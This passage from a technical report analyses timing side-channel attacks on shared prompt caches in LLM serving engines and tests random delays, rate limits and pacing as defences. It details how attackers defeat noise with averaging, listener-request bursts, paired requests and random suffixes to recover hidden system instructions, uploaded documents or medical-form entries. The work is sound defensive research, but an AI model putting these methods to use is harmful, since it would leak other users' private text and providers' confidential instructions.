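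Schinzel's results for smaller differences were erratic. Under the 10 ms delay, the test detected a difference of 5 microseconds with about 15,000 measurements but failed to detect differences of 10 to 40 microseconds. Still, the results suggest that an attacker can sometimes succeed with far fewer measurements than averaging would require, which is over three million for a difference of 5 microseconds.

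### Natural noise and the earliest response

The shortcut works best when the injected delay is the only noise. With natural variation in response times, an unusually fast miss may arrive before the cut-off and be mistaken for a hit. The attacker has to move the cut-off earlier to avoid these false alarms, and fewer hits then arrive before it.

With the same 116.8 ms gap, exponential delays averaging 500 ms and errors of 5% either way, natural bell-curve noise of 30 ms raises the number of measurements needed from 13 to about 20 for an attacker who uses the earliest response. If the natural noise is 300 ms, no practical number is enough for this method. The earliest response still comes 116.8 ms sooner on average for hits than for misses, but its variation shrinks too slowly as measurements are added. Averaging the responses still works, and needs about 270 measurements instead of 198. A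 noisy server is therefore still vulnerable to repeated measurements, though the attacker will have to use a different statistic.

Mayer and Sandin's *Time Trial* describes network delays as skewed, with several separate peaks, so real noise doesn't follow a bell curve. The paper advises against using either the minimum or the median. Morgan's *Web Timing Attacks Made Practical* (2015) found that the mean also breaks down quickly on network data. For example, a single response that arrives 10 seconds late adds about 50 ms to an average of 198 measurements, almost enough to move the average past the midpoint of a 116.8 ms gap.

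The usual remedy is the box test, which Crosby and colleagues introduced and Schinzel used. The attacker sorts each set of response times and keeps only the range between two chosen percentiles, such as the 5th and the 10th. If the ranges for the two sets don't overlap, the test treats the sets as different. A low range keeps much of the benefit of looking at the earliest responses, while excluding the slowest ones and the occasional abnormally fast one. The best percentiles depend on the noise, and Morgan's procedure finds them by training on sample data. The averaging formula therefore gives a useful estimate of how many measurements the attacker needs, not a guaranteed minimum.

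### When a probe can't be repeated

The calculations so far apply when the attacker can make repeated, independent measurements of an unchanged secret. BREACH meets this condition because the secret stays the same from one page to the next. Gluck and colleagues therefore suggest masking the secret with a new random value each time, so that the attacker has nothing constant to average. A shared prefix cache often doesn't meet the condition, because a probe that misses leaves its own text in the cache, a problem known as cache pollution.

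When a probe caches the text it tests, only the first probe is informative, and averaging it with later ones makes the difference harder to detect. Suppose a prober sends the same probe 198 times and nobody else has sent the text. The first probe takes 116.8 ms longer than a cache hit and the other 197 are hits, so the average rises by only 0.6 ms. With random delays of 500 ms, the average still varies by about 36 ms.

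Testing a long text in pieces wouldn't help a prober either. Suppose they sent the first tenth, then the first two tenths, and so on. If the text wasn't already cached, each probe would compute only the newest tenth, because the previous probe had stored the rest. The ten timing differences would add up to the same gap as a single probe of the whole text, but their sum would have about three times as much noise.

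Probes can also cause false alarms in later probes. Sun and Xiao tested a system that answers questions by retrieving passages from Wikipedia, and tried to determine which of four passages it had retrieved for a victim. In a follow-up estimate, 1.9% to 2.8% of their probes identified one of the three wrong passages as cached, partly because earlier probes had added it to the cache.

To get a second independent measurement, the attacker can wait for the cache entry to expire or evict it, as Song and colleagues did with batches of irrelevant prompts, but only the victim can put the secret back in the cache. If a popular application puts the same confidential instructions at the start of every request, its users will restore them within seconds, and the attacker can collect hundreds of measurements. A patient who fills in a medical form once provides only one measurement. The same random delay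 can therefore protect the form reasonably well but hardly protect the instructions at all.

More measurements remove random variation, but they can't correct an error that recurs each time, and some errors may recur even after the attacker clears the cache. When Song and colleagues tested a semantic cache, using five trials instead of one raised their accuracy in detecting hits from 81.4% to 95.4%, about what a majority vote over five independent trials would achieve. But the false alarm rate rose from 4.5% to 5.6%, while independent votes would have reduced it to about 0.1%. The false alarms probably had a cause that stayed the same in every trial, such as a stored question with a similar meaning.

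The last way to get repeated measurements is to take several at once, before the cache changes. An attacker can do this with listener requests, because each one queued behind a single probe has its own random delay but carries the same information about the probe. The attacker can then average across the listeners or look for the earliest one, and Sun and Xiao prove bounds for both methods. A network observer doesn't need listener requests, because one streamed answer already contains many pauses to average.

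### Delays fixed by the request

A service could give the same request the same delay every time, instead of a fresh random delay that repeated measurements can average out. Schinzel (2011) proposed this in *An Efficient Mitigation Method for Timing Side Channels on the Web* and called it "deterministic and unpredictable delay". The service calculates the delay from the request and a secret key. Repeating the request gives the same total time, and an attacker without the key can't tell how much of it is delay.

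Schinzel's example is a login page that takes 250 microseconds longer for valid user names than for invalid ones, or the reverse. With delays of up to 1,250 microseconds, most total response times could belong to either kind of name, however often the attacker repeats the measurement. If the delays are spread evenly, the attacker can still identify about 20% of names, because their totals are possible for only one kind. The other 80% stay hidden, and the average delay is the same as with an ordinary random delay. The delays also need to vary in fine enough steps. One example in a discussion on the Haskell-Cafe mailing list, where a contributor called tob pointed to Schinzel's method, was a delay that varies in steps of 100 ms, which leaves a difference of 1 ms easy to see.

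The method is less suitable for prefix caches, because many different requests can test the same text. An attacker can add a new random ending to the candidate text each time, so that the beginning still matches the cache but the whole request is new and gets a new delay. The attacker can then average out the delays, provided the victim restores the text to the cache between probes. The service could base the delay on only the first block of the prompt, so that changing the ending has no effect on it. The attacker could then send that block followed by random text, which is certain to miss the cache after the first block, and learn the delay from the response time.

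Cache pollution lets the prober get around the defence even more simply, by sending exactly the same request twice in quick succession. The second request is always a hit, because the first has just stored the text, and both receive the same delay. Subtracting the second response time from the first removes the delay and leaves, on average, the timing gap if the first request was a miss and zero if it was a hit. With a gap of 116.8 ms and natural noise of 30 ms, the bell-curve formula gives an advantage of 0.83 from these two requests, even if the delay is ten seconds long. Including the current time in the delay calculation would give the two requests different delays, so subtraction would no longer cancel them, but an attacker could then average the delay away like any other random delay.

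## Random delays tested against shared-cache attacks

Two papers from 2026 test random delays against attacks on a shared prefix cache and get different results, mainly because their attackers measure different things and interpret the measurements differently. In *Governing the KV Cache*, Addagada found that noise with a standard deviation of 20 ms almost completely stopped one attack. In *Where the Savings Go*, Sun and Xiao found that the same noise barely affected another attack, and that suppressing that attack could take delays averaging several seconds.

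### Noise of 20 ms in a simulation

Addagada's defence, KVGov, gives each user a cache salt, a secret value that keeps one user's requests from hitting another's stored text. To find out which parts of a defence matter, Addagada also tested several measures separately, including random noise, in a simulation of 1,000 trials. Every hit took exactly 5 ms and every miss 50 ms, and the noise followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 20 ms.

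The simulation models two published attacks. The first is based on PromptPeek (Wu et al., 2025). In Addagada's version, the attacker times a list of prompts that the victim might have sent. Cached prompts get faster responses than the others, and the attacker compares the resulting pattern of response times with the pattern expected for the victim. The attack succeeds if the correlation between the two patterns reaches 0.85, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means they are unrelated. It always succeeded without a defence, but with the noise it succeeded in only 0.3% of trials according to the paper's table, or 0.5% according to its text.

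The noise leaves most of the information in place, even though the simulated attack fails. With a gap of 45 ms and noise of 20 ms, the bell-curve formula gives an advantage of 0.74 from a single response time. The attack fails because its correlation threshold of 0.85 is too strict for noisy data. If half the listed prompts are cached, which makes the pattern as clear as possible, and the noise affects only the attacker's measurements, the correlation averages about 0.75, so most trials fall short of the threshold. Unrelated patterns would have a correlation near 0, so an attacker who knew about the noise could lower the threshold and still recognise a match.

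The fixed response times also make the noise look more effective than it would be on a real server. If the 20 ms noise were the only noise, the 116.8 ms gap Addagada measured on an A100 chip would give an attacker an advantage above 0.99 from one measurement. Adding bell-curve noise of 20 ms to a 5 ms hit also makes about 40% of response times negative, unless the simulation cuts them off, whereas a real service can only delay responses. Addagada acknowledges that real response times vary with scheduling, memory traffic and the network, and that tests with real attackers remain to be done.

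The second attack model, based on *InputSnatch*, succeeded in 100% of trials both with and without the noise. The simulation counts the attack as successful if the attacker's guess matches the cached tokens. It checks the cache directly and never uses a response time, so noise could not have changed the result. The result therefore doesn't show that the real attack can defeat random delays. The real attack has to infer a cache hit from response times, as Zheng and colleagues describe, and a large enough delay would make that harder.

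Addagada's simulation also models PromptPeek differently from the published attack. According to Sun and Xiao, the real attack uses the order in which responses come back from servers that process the requests with the longest cached beginnings first. The simulation therefore provides little evidence about how well random delays work against either published attack. It better supports the paper's main recommendation, a cache salt, because a salt prevents the cache hit itself, however an attacker analyses the timing.

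### Averaging in practice

Other researchers have rejected random noise because an attacker can average it out. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Assisted Side-Channel Attacks on Non-Prefix KV Cache in RAG*, present SpliceLeak, an attack on caches that can reuse a document from any position in a prompt. They write that random noise "is vulnerable to statistical averaging attacks" and propose making the server do the same amount of work for right and wrong guesses instead. (Elsewhere in the paper they suggest adding random numbers of dummy tokens, which is also a kind of noise.)

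SpliceLeak doesn't test its attack against random delays, but its figures allow an estimate. The attack measures each candidate word three times, and the typical gap between a right and a wrong guess is 104 ms. If noise of 20 ms were the only noise, the average of three measurements would fall on the wrong side of the midpoint about three times in a million. An attacker could overcome Addagada's setting without changing the attack.

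Yan and Zhang tested how much repeating measurements helps an attacker overcome the natural noise of an undefended server. They trained a classifier on eight summaries of each set of response times, including the mean, the minimum and several percentiles. The classifier would correctly rank a cache hit against a miss about 81% of the time with 10 measurements of each, and 96% with 20. Averaging 20 measurements instead of 10 would only have raised 81% to about 89%, so the attacker may also have benefited from the other summaries.

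Cache pollution makes it hard for an ordinary prober to get twenty measurements. The attack in *Where the Savings Go* avoids this by taking many measurements of a single probe.

### How one cache hit speeds up other requests

Serving engines such as vLLM and SGLang work in steps. In each step, the engine takes waiting requests in order of arrival until it has a certain number of tokens to process (2,048 in most of Sun and Xiao's vLLM experiments). It then runs the model once and releases that step's results together. As long as requests are waiting, the next step starts as soon as the last one ends.

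If a probe hits the cache, the engine has less work to do and starts the next request sooner. That request and every one after it finish earlier, until the queue is empty. Similarly, when a customer with a full trolley leaves a supermarket queue, everyone behind saves the time that customer would have taken, however many people are waiting.

Sun and Xiao demonstrated this on an otherwise idle vLLM server running an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on an L40S chip. They queued 16 listener requests behind a probe for a 1,024-token text. Each listener finished 68 to 69 ms earlier when the text was cached. The cache hit saved about 68 ms of computing only once, but it cut the listeners' combined wait by about 1.1 seconds. SGLang showed the same effect, with shifts of 9 to 389 ms for texts of 256 to 4,096 tokens. On both engines, the listeners revealed whether the text was cached with an advantage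 of at least 0.957.

The listeners don't contain the secret text, and each is a request for only one token of output. Making the probe's own response look like a cache miss therefore doesn't stop the attack, because the attacker can ignore that response.

The shift can also be much larger than the time the hit saves. All the requests in a step finish together, so a small saving can determine whether a listener fits into one step or has to wait for the next. In one experiment, Sun and Xiao chose request lengths to exploit this. A hit on a single 16-token block saves about 1 ms of computing, but of the eight listeners in the queue, one finished about 30 ms sooner and the other seven gained an entire step, or 156 to 162 ms each. The probe's own response time gave an advantage of only 0.07, compared with 0.987 for the listeners. An operator who based the delay on the probe's timing gap might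 make it more than a hundred times too small.

When delays are random, the number of listeners matters as much as the size of the shift, because having sixteen listeners is like measuring one probe sixteen times.

### The minimum delay against listeners

In Theorem 2, Sun and Xiao calculate how well this attack works when the service delays every response independently. The attacker places $k$ listeners in the step before the probe and $k$ more in the step after it. The first group finishes too early for the probe to affect it, so the attacker uses it as a reference. If the probe misses, the second group finishes later, relative to that reference, by the shift $s$.

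If the delays are Gaussian, the attacker compares the average response times of the two groups. The advantage is at least

$$2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{s}{2\sqrt{\sigma_e^2 + 2\sigma^2/k}}\right) - 1$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the injected delay, $\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation of the engine's own noise over the two steps, and $\Phi$ is again the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. This is the formula for a single measurement, with the shift in place of the timing gap and a different expression for the noise. Averaging over $k$ listeners reduces the squared standard deviation of the injected delay to $\sigma^2/k$ in each group, and taking the difference between two groups doubles it. The engine's noise doesn't shrink as $k$ grows, because a slow step holds up every listener in it.

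Against exponential delays with mean $\mu$, the attacker does better to compare the earliest response in each group. If the engine's noise is negligible, the advantage is at least

$$1 - e^{-ks/(2\mu)}$$

The earliest of $k$ exponential delays with mean $\mu$ averages $\mu/k$. With eight listeners in a group, a delay that averages one second for honest users averages an eighth of a second for the earliest response, which is the one the attacker uses.

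An operator can turn these formulas round to find the smallest delay that could limit the advantage to a chosen value $\varepsilon_0$:

$$\sigma \ge \sqrt{\frac{k}{2}}\,\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{4z^2} - \sigma_e^2} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \mu \ge \frac{ks}{2\ln\frac{1}{1-\varepsilon_0}}$$

Here $z$ satisfies $\Phi(z) = (1+\varepsilon_0)/2$, so $z = 0.126$ for an advantage of 0.1. The table shows the results of both formulas for the 1,024-token text, with a shift of 69 ms, a maximum advantage of 0.1 and no engine noise.

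| Listeners in each group | Gaussian delay, standard deviation | Exponential delay, average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 194 ms | 327 ms |
| 2 | 275 ms | 655 ms |
| 4 | 388 ms | 1.3 s |
| 8 | 549 ms | 2.6 s |
| 16 | 777 ms | 5.2 s |

With eight listeners in each group, the Gaussian delay needs a standard deviation of about 8 times the shift, and the exponential delay needs an average of about 38 times the shift. The Gaussian figures are smaller partly because they are standard deviations, not average waits. With the curve centred three standard deviations above zero, as in the previous section, a standard deviation of 549 ms means an average wait of about 1.6 seconds.

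These are minimum delays, because the theorem covers only one way of comparing the groups in each case, and an attacker may find a better comparison. They also depend on how many requests the attacker can send in a short burst. Halving the number of listeners halves the exponential delay needed, which is a reason to combine random delays with a limit on bursts.

A limit of 0.1 on the attacker's advantage applies to a single burst. If the victim sends the text only once, and hits and misses are equally likely, the attacker is right 55% of the time. But if the text keeps returning to the cache, the attacker can clear it and repeat the burst. With Gaussian delays, about 171 bursts would reduce the error rate to 5%.

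The theorem assumes that each response gets an independent delay. A service could instead give similar delays to responses that leave close together, so that averaging them removes less of the noise. Sun and Xiao prove that the required standard deviation still grows with the logarithm of the number of listeners if the delays are Gaussian and their correlation depends only on how far apart two responses are in the queue. The minimum is much lower, about 1.3 times the shift for eight listeners in each group, but they don't show that it is enough.

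They leave open whether other kinds of correlated delay would work better, such as suddenly delaying all later responses by the same amount. This is promising because such a delay would look like the effect of a cache miss. In the first formula, it would act like engine noise, which the attacker can't reduce by adding listeners.

### Delays added to recorded attacks

Sun and Xiao tested random delays by recording their attack on an idle, undefended server and then adding delays to the recorded response times. An operator can use the same method, since holding a finished response doesn't change how the engine processed it. The experiment used exponential delays and four kinds of burst, with 140 to 172 trials each for cache hits and misses. Sun and Xiao averaged the results for each delay setting over 20 sets of random delays.

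When the attacker averaged across the listeners, the mean delay had to reach 9 to 16 times the shift before the attacker's advantage fell to 0.1. This added an average of 0.15 to 4.9 seconds to every response, depending on the burst. The averaging formula from the previous section gives almost the same multiples, about 16 for the bursts with 16 listeners and 11 for the one with eight.

The next table shows how the four bursts fared against Addagada's 20 ms noise. The last column gives the minimum average for exponential delays when the attacker compares the earliest responses of two groups of eight. This minimum comes from the theorem, not the recordings.

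| Cached text | Average shift | Advantage with 20 ms noise | Minimum exponential delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 tokens | 10 ms | 0.67 | 0.39 s |
| 1,024 tokens | 69 ms | 0.986–0.989 | 2.6 s |
| 4,096 tokens | 312 ms | 0.986–0.989 | 11.8 s |
| 16 tokens, with request lengths chosen to fit the steps | 144 ms | 0.986–0.989 | 5.5 s |

The noise made a noticeable difference only for the 256-token text, where its standard deviation is twice the shift. The attacker still had an advantage of 0.67. The bell-curve formula gives an advantage of about 0.20 for a single listener and 0.68 for the average of 16, close to the measured value. In the other three cases the noise is at most 0.3 times the shift, so one listener would often have been enough.

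The delays in the last column far exceed the time the cache saves. A hit on the 1,024-token text saves a user about 68 ms. Protecting it takes an average delay of at least 0.6 seconds against the averaging attacker, and 2.6 seconds against one who looks for the earliest responses. Without a shared cache, each user would wait only the extra 68 ms. Sharing the cache and delaying responses would still save the provider computing time, but users would get slower service than they would without shared caching.

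### The same noise on a busy server

When the server is also handling other people's requests, a listener's finishing time depends on those requests as well as on the probe. The attacker therefore works out which listeners finished in the same step and where the boundaries between steps fall. A cache hit moves these boundaries along the attacker's queue. Sun and Xiao tested this with their replay of Azure traffic. Without added delays, the attack had an advantage of at least 0.98 at loads of up to half the server's capacity.

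Their original program identified the steps by looking for gaps between groups of responses. Noise of 20 ms partly filled those gaps, and the advantage fell to between 0.41 and 0.95. Full steps follow one another at a fairly regular interval, which the attacker can estimate from the listeners themselves. Reanalysing the same recordings by assigning each response to the step that best fitted this interval brought the advantage back to between 0.987 and 1.000.

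The second method works because a step is long compared with the noise. A full step took about 156 ms on the idle server, so the noise would have to shift a response by about 78 ms to make it look like part of a neighbouring step. That almost never happens when the noise has a standard deviation of 20 ms.

An operator who stopped after the first analysis would have overestimated the protection, the mistake Gray warned of in the tests of fuzzy time. The second result comes from only 40 to 66 trials each for hits and misses, so the exact advantage is uncertain, but the lowest lower bound among the 90% confidence intervals is 0.965.

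Sun and Xiao tried a range of delay sizes only on the idle server. A shorter delay might be enough under heavy traffic, but only until the traffic died down.

### Where the listener attack fails

The attack reveals whether a known text is in the cache, but it doesn't recover unknown text word by word. In the previous section's test with Wikipedia passages, Sun and Xiao knew when the victim asked a question and faced no added delays. They identified the retrieved passage 97% of the time on an idle server and 85% of the time on one at half capacity, compared with 25% for guessing. An attacker could use this to learn the subject of a private question without seeing any of its words.

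Larger steps make short texts harder to detect. On servers with an RTX PRO 6000 chip, where vLLM processes up to 8,192 tokens in a step by default, the attacker's advantage for a 1,024-token text was only 0.14 to 0.45. Spreading requests over several servers without regard to what each has cached also weakens the attack. With four servers, a single probe for a 1,024-token text had an advantage of 0.02 to 0.11, because it usually went to a server that had never processed the text. But honest users then miss the cache just as often. The attacker also raised the advantage to between 0.34 and 0.41 by sending a probe to every server.

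The attack also fails if the victim's text leaves the cache before the probe arrives, which the attacker's own requests can cause. In a test with a 70-billion-parameter model at half capacity, those requests helped push the text out in 37% to 54% of the trials intended as hits, and the advantage fell to about 0.45. *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels* (2026) describes a similar limit for PromptPeek. That attack recovered text of roughly constant length up to about 200 simultaneous users, then less as the server ran short of memory and discarded cached text sooner. Operators can't rely on this limit as a defence, because adding memory or promising customers a minimum storage time would remove it.

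The largest doubt is whether the attack works on big commercial services. The experiments in *Where the Savings Go* used vLLM and SGLang on the researchers' own servers. In *Isonomy*, Sun and Xiao later tested three commercial models through their providers' own services: Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 5.5. Their test didn't need a shared cache. In each trial they sent either a very long new prompt or a 64-token one, and checked whether the timing of other short requests sent around the same time revealed which. If timing doesn't reveal the long prompt, it should be even less able to reveal the smaller amount of work a cache hit saves.

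The long prompt's own response time revealed its length with an advantage of 0.79 to 0.997, so the test was sensitive enough to detect a large difference. The other requests revealed nothing beyond measurement noise. The highest upper bound for their advantage was 0.037, which limits the advantage for detecting a cache hit to 0.074 under Sun and Xiao's assumptions. They also gave the short requests a shared cached beginning to make the service more likely to route them to the same server, and still found no effect. The results cover only three models and the routes tested, but they suggest that listener requests mainly threaten smaller deployments, where an attacker's requests can easily end up in the same queue.

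An operator can run the same test before choosing a delay. If other requests reveal the long prompt, the delay has to protect against an attacker who times many of them. If they don't, the delay may only need to hide the probe's own timing gap, which an attacker can measure only once per secret. For a gap of 69 ms, limiting the advantage from that measurement to 0.1 still requires a total standard deviation of about 275 ms.

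The service should also delay every token in an answer by the same amount. As Yan and Zhang point out, if it holds back only the first token while the engine keeps generating, the later tokens come out in a burst. A prober could use the burst to estimate the delay and subtract it. If tokens normally arrive every 20 ms and the first ten arrive together, the service probably held the first one for about 180 ms.

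## Setting a rate limit and estimating what it prevents

The length of random delay a service needs depends on how many measurements an attacker can take, which a rate limit restricts. To judge a limit, an operator divides the number of requests an attack needs by the number the attacker can send each minute, then compares the resulting time with how long the secret stays in the cache. The number of requests needed depends heavily on what the attacker wants to learn. Recovering a hidden prompt can take thousands, while checking whether somebody has uploaded a particular document may take only one.

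### Requests or tokens

A rate limit can count requests, tokens or both. OpenAI limits both, per minute and per day, and a customer who reaches any of these limits has to wait. Sample values in its documentation are 60 requests and 150,000 tokens. If both apply per minute, a prober runs out of requests first unless their requests average more than 2,500 tokens.

The token limit therefore matters most when the secret is a long document. Song and colleagues tested whether a prober could tell which of 200 known documents, each about 12,000 to 24,000 tokens long, other users had uploaded, using one probe per document. A limit of 60 requests a minute lets the prober check all 200 in 3 minutes and 20 seconds. A limit of 150,000 tokens a minute raises that to 24 minutes, because at an average of 18,000 tokens the documents total 3.6 million tokens. If the cache keeps text for five minutes, the prober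 can check only about 41 documents under the token limit before the first entries expire.

The prober can easily get around this by testing only the first 2,000 tokens of each document, which are usually enough to identify it because a prefix cache matches text from the beginning. This reduces the total to 400,000 tokens, which takes less than three minutes. The timing gap between hits and misses is smaller, but the audit by Gu and colleagues found that they were about equally easy to distinguish for all prompts longer than roughly 1,000 tokens.

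A token limit should also count cached and uncached text in the same way. OpenAI returns the customer's remaining token allowance with each response. If a service deducted only the uncached part of a prompt, a prober could detect a hit from this number without timing anything. OpenAI avoids the problem by estimating a request's tokens from its length in characters. (It charges the maximum answer length instead if that is larger, but a probe asks for only one token of output.)

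### Average rate and burst size

"60 requests a minute" can mean several different limits. One common way to enforce a rate limit is a token bucket, whose "tokens" are permits to send a request and have nothing to do with words. The bucket holds up to $b$ permits and gains $r$ new ones each second until it is full. Each request uses one permit, and the service refuses or delays requests when the bucket is empty. In any period of $t$ seconds, a client can therefore send at most

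$$b + rt$$

requests. Sun and Xiao describe their attacker's rate budget with this formula, once for requests and once for input tokens, and add a cap on the number of requests in progress at the same time.

If a rate limiter adds one permit a second and stores up to 60, a client who has been idle can send 60 requests at once and 360 in total over five minutes. If it stores only one, the client can send 301 in five minutes but never two at once. This difference hardly affects a prober who sends single probes, but an attack that depends on a burst of requests may work under the first limit and fail under the second. A counter that allows 60 requests a minute and resets every minute is looser still, because a client can send 60 requests just before the reset and 60 just after it.

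OpenAI's *Troubleshooting API rate limits and 429 errors* warns customers that a limit of 60 requests a minute may also apply over one-second periods, so a short burst can fail even if the customer's average is low. OpenAI also refuses requests when a customer's traffic grows too quickly. As a rule of thumb, it advises customers who have reached a million input tokens a minute to increase their traffic by at most 50% every 15 minutes. Limiting growth protects the servers from sudden overload, but timing attacks send far too little traffic to trigger this limit.

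### Whose requests count together

The operator also has to decide whether a limit covers one user, one account, one organisation or the whole service. OpenAI applies its limits to organisations and to projects within them, so colleagues in the same organisation share one allowance.

This arrangement gives little protection when one organisation passes on requests from many customers, as relays and many applications do. The provider's limit has to be high enough for all of those customers combined, and one prober among them may be able to use much of it. Most large providers no longer share caches between accounts, so a prober is also most likely to find another person's text when many customers share one account in this way. The relay or application developer therefore needs to set a separate limit for each customer.

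OpenAI recommends that developers cap each user's daily, weekly or monthly usage, and consider reviewing users who exceed the cap. Those periods are suitable for preventing bulk misuse but too long to stop a timing attack. A user with a daily cap of 1,000 requests can send all of them during the five minutes that a secret stays in the cache. The limit has to apply over a period no longer than the cache lifetime, with a separate burst limit over a second or less.

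### Comparing the attack with the cache lifetime

Suppose the attacker's accounts can together send $R$ requests a minute, the secret stays in the cache for $T$ minutes, and each candidate takes $q$ requests to test. The number of candidates the attacker can test is

$$N = \frac{RT}{q}$$

At 60 requests a minute, an attacker who needs one request per candidate can test 300 candidates in five minutes and 86,400 in 24 hours. Shortening the cache lifetime from an hour to five minutes reduces the number they can test before an entry expires as much as lowering the limit from 60 requests a minute to five. The shorter lifetime might inconvenience honest users less, although those who return after a break would have to wait for the service to process their text again.

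$T$ should include any time the victim keeps using the text. According to Zheng and colleagues, OpenAI stated in its documentation in 2024 that cached text usually lasted 5 to 10 minutes without activity, and up to an hour when the service was quiet. Someone who continues a conversation for half an hour can keep its opening in the cache throughout.

Song and colleagues recovered the hidden instructions that a chatbot developer puts at the start of every prompt. They used a language model to guess the next token from the text recovered so far, and tested each guess by timing. Sun and Xiao report that this took 112.72 queries per token. An attacker allowed 5,000 requests a minute could therefore recover about 44 tokens a minute, while one allowed 60 requests a minute could recover fewer than three tokens in five minutes.

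The attack probably takes more queries than this. An earlier version of Song and colleagues' paper reports 111.46 queries and 5.57 guesses per recovered token, or about 20 queries per guess. That seems too few to include the requests that clear the cache, since each flush took 15. If the attacker flushes the cache before each of the ten timings for a guess, the total rises to about 950 requests per token, which would take 16 minutes at 60 a minute. The reported figure also leaves out tokens that the attack never recovered. When Song and colleagues included these in a simulation, the average rose from 119 to 215 queries per token.

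However, this attack can continue past five minutes, because the attacker can put the hidden instructions back in the cache at any time by sending the chatbot an ordinary message. The longest text that Song and colleagues recovered was 81 tokens and took 10,260 queries. At a limit of 60 queries a minute, that would take about three hours, which would slow the attacker but not stop them. The five-minute limit does apply to text that a victim sends only once, but cache pollution usually prevents the attacker from repeating those measurements anyway.

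The next table compares how long several attacks would take if the rate limit were the only restriction. The figure for SpliceLeak, the attack on caches that reuse documents from any position, comes from Sun and Xiao. The figure for the medical form is an average from the constrained *InputSnatch* experiment below, in which most attempts to recover the whole form failed.

| Goal | Requests | At 60 a minute | At 5,000 a minute |
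|---|---|---|---|
| Check one known document | 1 | 1 second | 0.01 seconds |
| Check 200 known documents | 200 | 3.3 minutes | 2.4 seconds |
| Recover one token with SpliceLeak | at least 63 | 1.1 minutes | 0.8 seconds |
| Recover one token of hidden instructions | 113 | 1.9 minutes | 1.4 seconds |
| Guess the entries in a medical form | 1,086 | 18 minutes | 13 seconds |
| Recover 81 tokens of hidden instructions | 10,260 | 2.9 hours | 2.1 minutes |

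No practical rate limit prevents the first attack, because a prober who wants to know about one merger document needs only one request. In the test with 200 documents, single probes detected 89% of the documents that were in the cache and gave false alarms for 5% of those that weren't. Someone who checks 200 documents when only one is in the cache can therefore expect about ten false alarms. A rate limit can still reduce the number of secrets at risk by limiting how many documents a prober can check.

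### InputSnatch under practical constraints

Zheng and colleagues' experiment with the medical form comes closest to testing a rate limit. They compared an unconstrained attack with one limited to 5,000 requests a minute, five minutes, and 250,000 tokens of cache memory, beyond which the victim's text would be pushed out. They tried four ways of choosing guesses: random draws from real patient conversations, naive Bayes (a simple statistical model that predicts each entry from those already found), a word-by-word search, and a fine-tuned language model.

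| How the attacker chose guesses | Disease found, unconstrained | Disease found, constrained | Whole form, unconstrained | Whole form, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draws | 60% | 45.5% | 22% | 8% |
| Naive Bayes | 59% | 54% | 26.5% | 12.5% |
| Word by word | 67.5% | 62% | 49% | 9.5% |
| Fine-tuned language model | 54% | 0% | 10% | 0% |

The constraints made it much harder for an attacker to recover the whole form, but often barely harder to recover the disease, which is probably the entry a patient would most want to keep private. The disease comes early in the form, after age and gender, so the attacker reaches it before running out of time.

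All three constraints applied together, but the recorded attempts and times suggest that the rate limit contributed nothing. Dividing the average number of attempts by the average time gives about 236 requests a minute for naive Bayes with the constraints and 239 without them. For the word-by-word search, both figures are about 387. The attack presumably waited for each response before choosing its next guess, and so never came near 5,000 requests a minute. (The times aren't exact. The constrained word-by-word search took 348 seconds on average, which is already more than five minutes.)

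Time and memory explain the results better. Without constraints, the word-by-word search averaged 11.5 million tokens and almost 22 hours per form. The naive Bayes attack averaged about 109,000 tokens, well within the memory limit, but took 12 minutes.

A lower limit of 60 requests a minute would have some effect. It would allow an attacker 300 requests in five minutes, less than a third of the 1,086 that the constrained naive Bayes attack used on average. Searching every age from 0 to 99 and both genders could take up to 102 requests, leaving about 200 to find the disease. But an attacker who already knows the patient's age and gender could use all 300 to find the disease, and one who wants to confirm a suspected diagnosis needs only one request.

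The limit also can't prevent the attacker from preparing. Zheng and colleagues used up to 900 timings to learn how response times depend on the number of cached blocks, and found that 600 were usually enough. Even at 60 requests a minute, an attacker can collect 600 timings in ten minutes, and can do so long before the victim uses the service.

### Bursts of listener requests

A prober who has to queue listener requests around each probe needs more requests per candidate. On an idle vLLM server, Sun and Xiao needed four: a long request to keep the engine busy, the probe and two listeners. For a 1,024-token text, the four requests total about 9,200 tokens. An account limited to 60 requests and 150,000 tokens a minute could therefore test about 15 texts a minute.

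Under load, the attack took 20 requests for a 4,096-token text, 52 for a 1,024-token text and 176 for a 256-token text. Shorter texts need more requests because a cache hit moves the queue by fewer tokens, so the attacker needs shorter listeners to measure the movement and more of them to fill each of the engine's steps. One reading uses about 17,000 to 22,000 input tokens, so a limit of 150,000 tokens a minute would allow roughly seven or eight readings a minute. The limit of 60 requests a minute is stricter for all three lengths. Under it, the attacker could test three 4,096-token texts a minute, about one 1,024-token text a minute, or one 256-token text every three minutes.

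These attacks also depend on speed. Another user's request that arrives among the listeners can spoil the measurement, so the attacker wants to send them all before that happens. If other requests arrive at random at a rate of $\lambda$ per second, the probability that none arrives during a window of $w$ seconds is

$$e^{-\lambda w}$$

The table shows how fast the attacker must send requests for this probability to be 80% on an L40S chip. The burst contains one fewer request than the total because the attacker sends the first request before the window opens.

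| Cached text | Requests in the burst | Speed needed with 0.5 other requests a second | Speed needed with 2.27 other requests a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,096 tokens | 19 | 42 a second | 236 a second |
| 1,024 tokens | 51 | 118 a second | 655 a second |
| 256 tokens | 175 | 410 a second | 2,280 a second |

The second rate of traffic, 2.27 requests a second, was half the server's capacity in one replay. At that rate, the attacker has to send the 51 requests for a 1,024-token text within about 76 ms. A limit on the average rate doesn't prevent this, because the attacker can wait a minute before the next burst. A bucket that holds 60 permits doesn't prevent it either, because the burst needs only 51. If the service also enforces the limit over each second, an account needs a limit of about 3,000 requests a minute to send 51 at once. An attacker could instead use six accounts with limits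 of 600 a minute, each of which can send ten requests in a second.

### Spacing requests out

An operator could go further and pace requests, admitting only one every few milliseconds across all accounts. Pacing lengthens the attacker's burst, which gives other people's requests more time to interrupt it. Sun and Xiao approximated pacing by spacing out the attacker's own requests in their replay of Azure traffic. With a spacing of 5 ms, the advantage for 1,024-token texts fell from at least 0.98 to between 0.56 and 0.66. For 4,096-token texts, which need fewer listeners, it stayed between 0.94 and 0.99 at 5 ms and fell only to between 0.69 and 0.84 at 20 ms.

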